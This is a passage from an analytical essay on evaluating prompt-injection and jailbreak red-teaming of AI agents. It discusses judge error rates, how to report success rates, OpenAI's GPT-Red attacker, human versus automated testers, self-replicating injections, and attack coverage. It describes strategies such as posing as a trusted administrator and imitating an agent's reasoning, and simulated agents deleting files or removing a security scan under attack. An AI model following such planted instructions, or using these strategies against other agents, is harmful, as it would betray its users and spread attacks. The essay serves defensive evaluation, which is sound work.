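| Three chat models | The same responses | 81–94% | 6–65% | *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Malicious code | 62.5% | 98.8% | Horal and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | Malicious code | 88.2% | 75.0% | Horal and colleagues |
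| GPT-5-mini | Attacks on a Qwen3-4B agent | 52.3% | 100% | *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* |
| GPT-5-mini | Attacks on a GPT-5 agent | 29.4% | 100% | *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* |

In the last two rows, the judge, GPT-5-mini, often predicted from the agent's first response that an attack would succeed when it later failed. These errors wasted queries but didn't inflate the published rates, because the judge's verdicts only guided the search and AgentDojo's checks decided the final score. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The judge was right 85.9% of the time about the GPT-5 agent and only 53.1% about the Qwen agent, because most attacks on GPT-5 failed and the judge recognised most of those failures.

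Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to a success rate:

measured rate = (recall × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates from 300 human-labelled conversations that its judge has a false-alarm rate of about 12% and misses about 15% of real successes. With these error rates, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as 48.5%, but a true rate of 1% would be measured as 12.7%. False alarms therefore make up a larger share of the measured rate as an agent becomes safer. The paper gives an error margin of about 2.5 percentage points, but by the same calculation, the measured rate falls within that margin only when the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%.

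Repeated attempts make a judge's errors matter more. A judge that mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in an attack that tries many slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision. The judges in the study did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. However, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. Collecting several flagged responses for each request, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable.

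The choice of judge can reverse an attack's ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A simple program that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success scored the attack at 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. A model that judged whether the responses were specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one target and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

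Judges aren't always this poor. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), people confirmed 94.2% of the successes that a panel of three models had reported. Horal and colleagues had the opposite problem in their contest, where the automatic code scan missed successes:

| Tournament | Automatic scan alone | Final score, with human review |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.8% | 27.83% |
| Second | 28.7% | 34.93% |
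| Third | 7.8% | 12.29% |

The contest also counted harmful explanations, which a code scan can't detect, and this probably accounts for part of the gap. Human review can lower a score too. When OpenAI reran attacks from a public contest on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but human reviewers found that it was an error. Reviewers who read only the recorded successes can't raise the success rate, so they should also read a sample of the failures.

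A further worry is that a judge may favour models related to it, which would bias comparisons between developers.

### The harness and safeguards

An attack's success rate applies to a particular deployment, and the rate can be very different for the same model in another. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), one coding agent carried out an added operation in 297 of 300 tasks, while another agent using the same model did so in none.

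A more elaborate harness isn't necessarily safer. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tested a model that operates phone apps, first in a simple harness and then in one with planning, error recovery and memory. Attacks succeeded at least as often in the second harness, in 52.3% of the tasks that could be scored, and the agent completed slightly fewer of its users' tasks. *SafeHarness* (2026) compared three harnesses under five security settings. Without protection, the harness with lasting memory had the highest rate of unsafe behaviour, about 62%. With full protection, a harness in which two agents debate each action had the lowest attack success rate, but it also blocked the most actions and had the largest drop in completed tasks.

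Whether an attack succeeds also depends on safeguards outside the model. OpenAI says that one of its main tests of GPT-5.6 overstates what real attackers could achieve, because it leaves out the protections in the finished product. The bakery's owner needs the attack success rate with the bank's 500-euro hold in place, while the model's developer needs the rate without it, to see how much depends on the hold. A good record provides both rates. Shaw's software logs the actions that a safeguard blocks, so a tester can distinguish an agent that was stopped while trying to steal from one that never tried.

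### Scoring the user's task

Testers need to score the agent on the user's task both with and without an attack, because an agent can avoid attacks by doing no useful work. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, an agent built on Gemma3-4B resisted white-box attacks better than one built on Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks without an attack, so some of its apparent security may have come from its limited ability to complete tasks.

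Even then, separate averages can hide the most dangerous failures. Suppose the bakery's agent sends money to a thief in 30 of 100 runs and pays the miller in 70. The thefts might all occur in the 30 runs where the miller goes unpaid, and the miller's complaint would alert the owner. Or they might all occur in runs where the miller is paid, and the owner would notice nothing until the next bank statement. To distinguish these cases, *IterInject* (2026) also reports joint success, the share of runs in which the agent completes both the attacker's task and the user's.

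### What a published rate should state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a rate measures before comparing it with another, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. Nguyen and colleagues add that the attacks should have equal numbers of attempts. For agents, a reader needs at least these facts:

- **The count.** Whether the rate is per attempt, per scenario or within k attempts, with the value of k, the number of scenarios and the queries spent on practice.
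- **The harm.** Exactly what the agent had to do for the attack to succeed, and where the scenarios came from.
- **The attacker.** What it could edit, what it knew and saw, whether it could adapt, and how the testers excluded invalid attacks.
- **The deployment.** The model's version and settings, the harness, the tools and permissions, and which safeguards were on.
- **The judge.** Who or what decided, with precision and recall measured against human verdicts on the same kind of attack and target.
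- **The user's task.** How often the agent completed it without an attack, under attack, and in the runs where the attack succeeded.

For the bakery, the core of such a report might be: "We sent 20 emails in each of 50 scenarios, with the 500-euro hold switched on. Money reached the wrong account in 15 of 1,000 runs, across 6 scenarios. The agent paid the right bill in 940 runs, including 12 of those 15."

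## Whether attacker models find failures that people miss

An attack success rate measures how often attacks worked, but not whether people would have found the same failures without a model's help, which matters to a company deciding how to spend its testing budget. People can miss a failure in several ways. The bakery's human testers might know that a stranger's email could redirect a payment, but fail to write one that works. They might write several that work but miss a very different approach. Or they might test only the inbox, forgetting that strangers can also send calendar invitations. A model could be far better than people at writing the email and still not try calendar invitations.

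### Five hundred people against published defences

The best evidence for human testers comes from Nasr and colleagues, who in October 2025 attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four methods: calculating from a model's internals which changes to the text would help the attack, training an attacker model by reinforcement learning, having a language model repeatedly alter the most promising attacks, and running an online contest with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. Together, the contestants succeeded in every scenario they faced, while the static attacks used for comparison succeeded in none.

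Both people and programs attacked two of the defences. "Spotlighting" puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. "Prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on the user's task. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the automated search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. The contestants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Both the contestants and the search beat the defences without much trouble, but we can't rank them from these numbers because one is a rate and the other a count.

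The contestants' perfect record is a group result, because a scenario counts as broken if any one of the 500 breaks it. If each contestant had only a 1% chance of breaking a given scenario, independently of the others, 500 contestants would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success, and five would have about a 5% chance. The company that sells the bakery's agent might hire five testers, but it is unlikely to hire 500.

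Nasr and colleagues also didn't run every method on every defence. They picked the one they thought most likely to work, because they wanted to show that some determined attacker could beat the defences. They still call human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, and describe the existing automated methods as slow, expensive and routinely outperformed by experts.

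Their explanation is partly historical. In most of computer security, people find the best attacks, using programs as tools. Programs do better on their own only where the attack is a simple search, such as fuzzing or password guessing. Image classifiers were an exception, because algorithms that needed little computation could fool them far more reliably than any person could. Researchers then expected similar algorithms to work on language models, but the results were disappointing. Whether this history still applies depends on the kind of program searching for attacks. A capable language model can read the target's reply and work out why an attack failed, which an algorithm that swaps words according to a calculation can't do.

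### Automation on a public hacking platform

Some evidence from earlier in 2025 already favoured automation. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a free hacking-puzzle platform run by their company, Dreadnode. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 players on 30 puzzles, in which players attacked a protected language model, for example to extract a secret from it. Players who used automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for players who worked by hand.

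"Automation" here covers any program that sends messages, including a short script that runs through a list. Most of the puzzles also resemble a chatbot more than an agent with a mailbox. So the study is better evidence for the value of persistence than of attacker models. Persistence clearly helped on this platform, where only about 2% of attempts succeeded but players eventually solved almost half of the puzzles they took on. On the hardest puzzle, 0.03% of 55,201 attempts succeeded, or about one in 3,300. Someone typing one message a minute would need 55 hours to send 3,300 messages.

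The gap of 22 percentage points is harder to interpret, because Mulla and colleagues inferred from the traffic whether players had used a program, rather than asking them. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and then two language models sorted the less obvious cases, and a session counted as automated if either language model labelled it that way. Under these rules, a visitor who tries five messages and loses interest counts as a manual failure, while anyone who has written a script has already shown some skill and commitment. This would make automation look better than it is. Easy puzzles create a bias in the other direction, since a player who solves one in three messages counts as a manual success. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated, but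 the larger problem is that players who automate differ in skill and commitment from those who don't.

The same difficulty affects their comparison of pure and mixed approaches. Players who used only automation solved 76.9% of their puzzles, and those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. Players may have switched methods when the first one failed, so the lower rate doesn't show that manual work did harm. On some puzzles that called for a creative idea, manual players who succeeded took about a fifth as long as those using automation. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out thoroughly. That advice is sensible, but their figures don't show the combination doing best.

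### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Automated attackers were weak in 2024 because they tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work, as OpenAI described at the time in *Advancing Red Teaming with People and AI*. With GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, OpenAI is trying to get attacks that are both new and effective by making the old ones stop working during training.

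GPT-Red, the attacker model, trains through self-play, at the same time as its targets. In each round, the software picks a task for the target, a place where GPT-Red may write, and a harmful goal. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, revises it and submits a final version. The software checks that the attack is valid, inserts it and lets the target continue with its task. GPT-Red learns from the attacks that succeed, while the targets learn from resisting attacks and finishing the user's work. Once the targets have learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red gains nothing more from it and has to find another.

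In OpenAI's smaller experiments with this method, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to stop an approach, then recovered as the attacker moved on to another. The attacker started with simple attempts to override the target's instructions and used more elaborate deceptions only later. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target, so the attacker wasn't just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a fixed target, the attacker did well mainly against that target.

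GPT-Red also practised on a wide range of red-teaming scenarios, which OpenAI adapted from the tasks it already used to train its products. They included web browsing, email and calendars, calls to outside software, and coding, and in some the attack had to be an image. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run but doesn't say how much it cost. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and is far larger than attackers such as PISmith's.

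### The comparison with people

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI built a copy of the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios or goals, but it and the people worked under different conditions. Two further results in OpenAI's paper help show how much this difference matters. The table lists them alongside results for PIMiner, the prompted attacker that keeps notes, which other researchers ran on 21 of the contest's scenarios.

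| Attacker | Practice on the target | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants | Not stated in OpenAI's comparison | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one attack | None | About the same as the contestants |
| GPT-5.5 with access to the target | Repeated trials | Much higher than with one attack |
| GPT-Red with access to the target | Repeated trials | 84% |
| PIMiner, using Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to ten tries | 61.9% |

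GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without seeing the target. Access to the target raised its success rate considerably. Training appears to help further, since GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of trials. GPT-Red also tended to use more trials. PIMiner's result suggests that a general-purpose model with a good set of notes and a few attempts can achieve much of GPT-Red's success rate, although its 21 scenarios are a small sample and may have been easier or harder than OpenAI's.

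Practice alone can greatly raise an attacker's success rate. Suppose each draft has an independent 13% chance of working, and the attacker can test drafts and submit one that worked. After 13 drafts, the attacker has a 1 − 0.87¹³, or about 84%, chance of having at least one that works. Real drafts aren't independent, and almost nothing works in some scenarios, so GPT-Red's success surely took more than luck and repetition. But an attacker no more skilled than the contestants could in principle close the whole gap with about a dozen trials per scenario.

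GPT-Red's trials were also unusually informative. Its tool for querying the target could return the full record of what the target did, the probabilities of the words it produced, and comments from judge models. OpenAI can provide the word probabilities because it owns the target. Dziemian and colleagues' contestants saw much less, though they were well informed by the standards of a real attack. GPT-Red could also write programs to run many trials at once. In one example from a different task, it tested five versions of a message five times each and then submitted one that had worked.

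OpenAI doesn't say how many tries went into each human attack in the comparison, and it isn't clear what the 13% measures. The announcement presents both figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper refers to average attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues' contest had 41 scenarios, and no whole number of successes out of 41 gives 84% or 13%, so the figures must be averages over several attacks or come from a different number of scenarios. If 13% is the average for individual human attacks, it includes the failures of weak contestants. That would explain why people only matched an untested draft from GPT-5.5, when a person who had tested and revised an attack ought to do better.

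The comparison also doesn't show which scenarios each side broke. If there were 100 scenarios, the announcement's figures would mean that GPT-Red broke 84 and people broke 13, so people would have missed at least 71 of the failures GPT-Red found. The 13 that people broke could all be among GPT-Red's 84, in which case a company could drop its human testers and lose nothing on this test. But they could also all be among the 16 that GPT-Red failed to break, and then the company would miss 13 failures that only people found.

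GPT-Red's success rate also depends on the target model. GPT-5.1 was several versions old by July 2026. When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. In the same contest setting, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which had trained on its attacks.

OpenAI says in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, since people may come up with new scenarios or with classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because people had already decided which agent to attack in the contest, where the attacker could write and what harm to aim for. GPT-Red only filled in the text. In the bakery example, this would mean giving the attacker model the inbox and the idea of a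 false payment, and asking it only to write the email. OpenAI has good evidence that a trained attacker with plenty of practice can write an email that works more often than the contestants did. It has not shown that the same attacker would beat skilled people who had equal practice, or that it would have thought of the calendar.

### Attacks on working agents

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent that the company Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation of it, in which GPT-Red could see the agent's tool calls. GPT-Red's goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to get the agent to order an item costing over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising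 in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the live agent. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested by the time of the announcement.

The attack carried over to a system with real stock and real customers, which answers a doubt about the simulated inboxes and banks used in most of the research. The result is weaker evidence that people would have missed the failure. OpenAI doesn't report asking anyone to try the same three goals by hand, and the trick that worked was posing as a trusted administrator, which is among the first things a human con artist would think of. An outsider would also have had to work without the simulation or build one.

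A second test measures more cleanly what training added, although people again took no part. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each attacked a version of OpenAI's Codex coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. They tried to steal data in ten scenarios that were not used in GPT-Red's training. Both used the same harness, which let them choose which scenario to work on next and apply what they had learned in earlier ones. OpenAI ran each attacker three times from a fresh start. Both attackers made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

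Equal access makes this comparison fairer than the one with the contestants, and the pattern is more informative than an average over ten scenarios. If training only made attacks quicker to find, GPT-5.5 should have caught up as it did more work, but it stopped making progress. A company that relied on an ordinary model might conclude from the stall that the remaining scenarios were safe.

### New kinds of attack

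Breaking more scenarios is less impressive if every success uses a trick that testers already know. OpenAI has offered three examples of something newer.

In December 2025, OpenAI updated its Atlas browser agent after an automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI reported that the attacker used strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is the most direct claim that a model found what people had missed, but it is hard to assess because OpenAI didn't publish a list of the strategies or say how much time the human campaign took.

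The second is an attack in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. An early version of GPT-Red found this serious and general weakness without human guidance, and OpenAI reports success rates reaching 95% or more against GPT-5.1. OpenAI also says that academic researchers independently discovered the same attack at about the same time, so people would have found it without the model. The model's discovery is still useful to defenders, since criminals may be looking for such attacks too.

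The third example is a prompt injection that copies itself. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw one on June 27, 2026 and disclosed it on September 25. This kind of text makes an agent do something for the attacker and also repeat the text where others will read it. For example, the bakery's agent might answer a poisoned email from the miller and include the poisoned text in its reply. If the miller's customers and suppliers use agents too, one message could spread through all of them like a computer worm.

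In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent's reply carried the hidden text to the recipient. In another, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file. In a third, it removed a security scan from a script for building software. All of the examples were simulated, and Cross notes that each shows a single agent copying the text, not a chain of agents passing it along. IT之家's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the researchers as saying they published because the type of attack was new, not because of any real incident.

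GPT-Red deserves less of the credit for this discovery than the headlines suggest. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had given the attacker the extra goal of making the target repeat the injection in a public place. So in those experiments, people supplied the idea of copying and the attacker worked out how to do it. A GPT-Red-style model based on GPT-5.4-mini found the attacks that spread through email and files, but the most complicated attack, which led an agent through a series of Slack messages, came from an ordinary GPT-5.5 running in the Codex harness. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had already demonstrated self-copying prompts against AI email assistants in 2024.

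Discovery currently seems to start with a person who suspects that a kind of harm is possible. The attacker model then quickly establishes whether today's agents are vulnerable to it and in how many ways. This was useful even for a two-year-old suspicion, because OpenAI's own models were still vulnerable.

### What human testing costs

Published prices for expert red-teaming are rare, but *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gives one. The paper tests a defence that turns all outside text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. Seven experienced red-teamers, who could see the agents' replies and tool calls, spent a total of 144 hours attacking four models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. This cost about $20,000, or roughly $139 an hour and $5,000 per model.

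The same study also used two automated attackers, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that prompted a language model to revise its attacks. Its main results pool the attacks found by people and programs. Each attack ran against all six models, and a case counted as broken if any attack worked. Without the defence, the pooled attacks broke 19.0% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Seven fixed templates had broken 0.8% and 0.0% on a broader set of AgentDojo tasks. The pooled figures don't show whether people or programs contributed more, but a defender should want them because an attacker can use any attack that works, whoever wrote it.

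Automated testing can cost far less than human testing. At the rate PIMiner gives for reinforcement learning against a model such as GPT-5, the $20,000 paid to seven experts would buy nearly two million queries. That rate excludes the cost of the attacker model, the engineers who set it up and anyone who checks the results, so the true difference is smaller. Training GPT-Red, by contrast, must have cost vastly more than $20,000, which makes sense only for a company that can use the attacker on one model after another.

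Finding a failure can also be expensive even when each query is cheap, as PISmith's repeated failures in the same scenarios showed. Two million queries aimed at the bakery's inbox would not test its calendar.

When the software company updates the bakery's agent, an automated attacker can start again the same evening. Repeating the expert exercise after every monthly update would cost $240,000 a year if each one were as large as the first. Most companies would reasonably use experts less often and for different work. A day of an expert's time, at $139 an hour, costs about $1,100. For the bakery's agent, the expert would probably do better to spend that day listing everywhere a stranger can write and every way the agent could lose money, and to leave most of the emails to the attacker model.

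## What coverage means, and why many successes can mislead

Listing every place where a stranger can write and every way the agent could lose money is also a first step towards measuring coverage, how much of the range of possible failures a test has examined. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, estimate that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible attacks just 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so any test tries practically none of them. Testers therefore have to sort attacks into kinds and record which kinds they have tried, and the same test can look thorough or careless depending on what they sort by.

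### Five dimensions

For an agent like the bakery's, at least five things can vary:

- the place where the attacker writes, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a supplier's web page
- the harmful goal, such as a false payment, a leaked customer list or a deleted invoice
- the kind of strategy, such as posing as someone with authority or pretending that the user's task is already finished
- the medium, such as typed text or words inside a scanned image
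- the length of the interaction, from a single message to a correspondence that builds up over weeks

Researchers differ in which of these they use. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming system from Google that counts combinations of a harmful consequence, a method and the environment that holds the planted text. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) also tracks the sequence of tools that leads to the harm, and whether the trouble starts with the user or with something the agent reads. The bakery's agent might leak an account number by email or by typing it into a web form, and a filter on outgoing mail would stop only the email. PIAtlas, a catalogue by Damianakis and Psounis, sorts by strategy alone. Its six classes include faking the source of the text, hiding its meaning from filters and giving the agent a reason to comply.

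Suppose a tester sends the bakery's agent 10,000 emails that use ten kinds of strategy, all asking for a false payment. This test is thorough on strategy but covers almost nothing else. If the full lists had five places, six goals, ten strategies, two media and two lengths, there would be 1,200 combinations, and the 10,000 emails would have covered only ten of them.

A claim to have covered every entry on every list can be nearly as weak. Ten well-chosen tests could include each place, goal, strategy, medium and length at least once and still leave 1,190 of the 1,200 combinations untried. ASPIRE reports that its tests reached all the environments and 98.4% of the tools, which is useful to know but doesn't mean that they included every method in every environment. Testers don't need to try every combination, since some make no sense and many failures share a cause, but they should be able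 to say which ones they skipped and why.

Gaps of this kind have already caused trouble for large developers, and Damianakis and Psounis collect examples in their paper on AutoPI, the attacker they built around PIAtlas. Anthropic trained early versions of a Claude model to recognise attacks in tool results, and those versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in. Google DeepMind found that one of its Gemini models resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique, imitating the structure of the conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't use it enough.

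### The PIPETTE experiment

The PIPETTE study by He and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether retraining an agent on a larger collection of successful attacks protects it better. The researchers ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. They kept every attack that succeeded. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

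He and colleagues then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection separately and tested the two agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks that were in neither collection. One was a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, and the other two were automated searches that could revise an attack about 250 times per task. The most successful attack on the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection hijacked it in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the most successful attack on the agent trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection.

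They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second way of retraining, making four set-ups in all. In reinforcement learning, the agent practises on attacked tasks and earns a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy what the original model did when there was no attack. The last column of the table shows the results for PIPETTE's own attacker, which the researchers designed to find a wider range of strategies.

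| Model and retraining method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks | After PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

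PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. In the fourth, supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, its defence was better by one task.

### How much a gap of eight tasks can prove

The difference between 19 and 11 tasks out of 40 is 20 percentage points. If we treat the two agents' results as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.106

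or 10.6 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −1 to +41 points. The true difference could therefore be zero, or twice as large as the one the researchers saw.

This calculation ignores that both agents faced the same 40 tasks. If the 11 hijacked tasks were all among the 19, the agents differed on only eight tasks, and all eight went against PISmith. Two equally secure agents would produce a result this lopsided less than 1% of the time. If the 11 and the 19 had no task in common, the agents differed on 30 tasks, and equally secure agents would split them at least this unevenly about 20% of the time. We can't tell from the totals alone which case is closer to the truth. Neither calculation allows for luck in the retraining, since training a model twice on the same attacks can produce somewhat different agents.

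The other three set-ups add little evidence because their gaps are only one or two tasks, well within chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were also almost the same size (1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer), so those results barely test whether a bigger collection helps. If each set-up were a coin toss, PISmith would do worse in at least three of the four about 31% of the time.

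The one large gap has another possible explanation. The Qwen3-4B agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks finished 53 of 97 ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. The agent trained on PISmith's attacks finished 59, and the original model finished 60. The first agent may look more secure partly because it got less done, though six fewer tasks out of 97 seems too small a difference to explain the whole gap.

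Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study, leads with the larger collection's loss in three of four tests. Zorz later calls the test small, and also tough because He and colleagues chose tasks in which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across all of AgentDojo.

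He and colleagues conclude only that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a better defence. The evidence supports this, but not the stronger claim that more attacks make agents less secure. PIPETTE's own attacker produced the largest collection of attacks for both models (8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-3.1-8B), and its collections gave the best defence in every row of the table.

### Old strategies in new words

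He and colleagues think the likely cause is mode collapse, the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat one kind of attack that works. Rewarding an attacker for each success gives it no incentive to find a second strategy once the first works on many tasks. PISmith's 7,132 attacks covered 385 tasks, about twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer's attacks did, but they could still have used only a few strategies.

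Both attackers have features meant to prevent this, but they vary the wording of attacks. PISmith's encourages less predictable word choices. In some experiments, RL-Hammer was rewarded for attacks that shared few phrases with one another, or whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were far apart. It earned the reward by changing capital letters, rewording sentences and adding irrelevant text, but kept the same strategy.

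The bakery's inbox shows why this is so easy. Suppose one planted email says that the flour bill is settled and moves on to a new payment, and another says that the landlord's question has been answered and moves on to sending out a customer list. The emails share almost no wording, and no names, amounts or addresses, but both falsely imply that the agent's current job is over. A measure of wording would count them as two attacks, but training an agent on both would expose it to only one strategy. Comparing whole texts can also undercount strategies, because a single email that combines several would be treated as one.

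To measure strategy directly, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out the details of the task. They condensed these descriptions into a short list of recurring strategies. A second model then scored how fully the list explained attacks outside the collection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). RL-Hammer's score levelled off early in training, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE's attacker, which receives extra reward for a successful attack that the current list can't explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

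These scores fit the researchers' explanation, but they are weaker evidence than they look. PISmith's collection only grew, so it can't have lost strategies. A falling score must partly reflect how the collection was summarised, and He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies were crowding out rare ones. The outside attacks all came from one family, which imitates chat formatting. PIPETTE's attacker was also trained on the same kind of score later used to measure its advantage and, as He and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement. They also say they haven't established that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defence.

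A better test would hold the number of attacks fixed and vary only their range. Damianakis and Psounis cite a jailbreak study that did this and found that training on a wider range of techniques increased resistance to unfamiliar attacks. They also cite an earlier prompt-injection experiment in which adding machine-made attacks that clustered around two patterns raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

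The full PIPETTE method also teaches the agent, during retraining, to check whether each planned action serves what the user asked for. With both parts, the automated searches succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks on each of three models. Before retraining, the stronger search had succeeded in 92.5% of the tasks on one of them, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The retrained Qwen3-4B finished 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 for the original. The automated searches used an attacker model with only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker might do better.

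### How OpenAI widened its attackers' range

OpenAI's researchers had run into the wording problem two years earlier. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the job in two to get attacks that were both varied and effective. One model proposed many different harmful goals, and a second learned to write attacks that achieved them. The attacks scored well on the usual measures of diversity, but when the researchers read them, they found that the attacker often used a fairly small set of tactics across the many goals. In response, they had the attacker make several attempts in a row and rewarded it when a new attack differed from its earlier ones in style or tactics.

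For GPT-Red, OpenAI changed the targets instead. In preliminary experiments with a single target, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. Training against many targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged it to look for each target's particular weakness. To demonstrate this, OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the others, and OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned to tailor its strategies to the target.

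This is good evidence that the attacks differed from target to target. It is less clear that they differed in strategy, because an attack can fail on a second model just because its wording suits only the first. OpenAI judged from reading examples that GPT-Red produces varied attacks within a single scenario, but it gives no count of strategies to compare with another attacker's.

OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Its high success rates with typed prompt injections are therefore weak evidence that it would find attacks involving a forged scan of an invoice, or a fake supplier who spends three weeks gaining the agent's trust. Its training also excluded attacks that need both an email and a matching calendar entry, because of the limits on what GPT-Red may edit.

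### Success rate against coverage

AutoPI lets us compare success and coverage directly. Its attacker model works through the 132 detailed entries in the PIAtlas catalogue, writes an attack of each kind for each scenario, and then reworks the ones that fail. Alternatively, it can skip the catalogue and keep refining one attack already known to work well. The success rate of more than 70% on AgentDojo mentioned earlier came from combining the two approaches. Separately, they gave very different results against an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B. Damianakis and Psounis compared them with PIMiner and with Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on increasingly resistant targets:

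| Attacker | Scenarios broken, at equal computing cost | Techniques with at least one success, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 |
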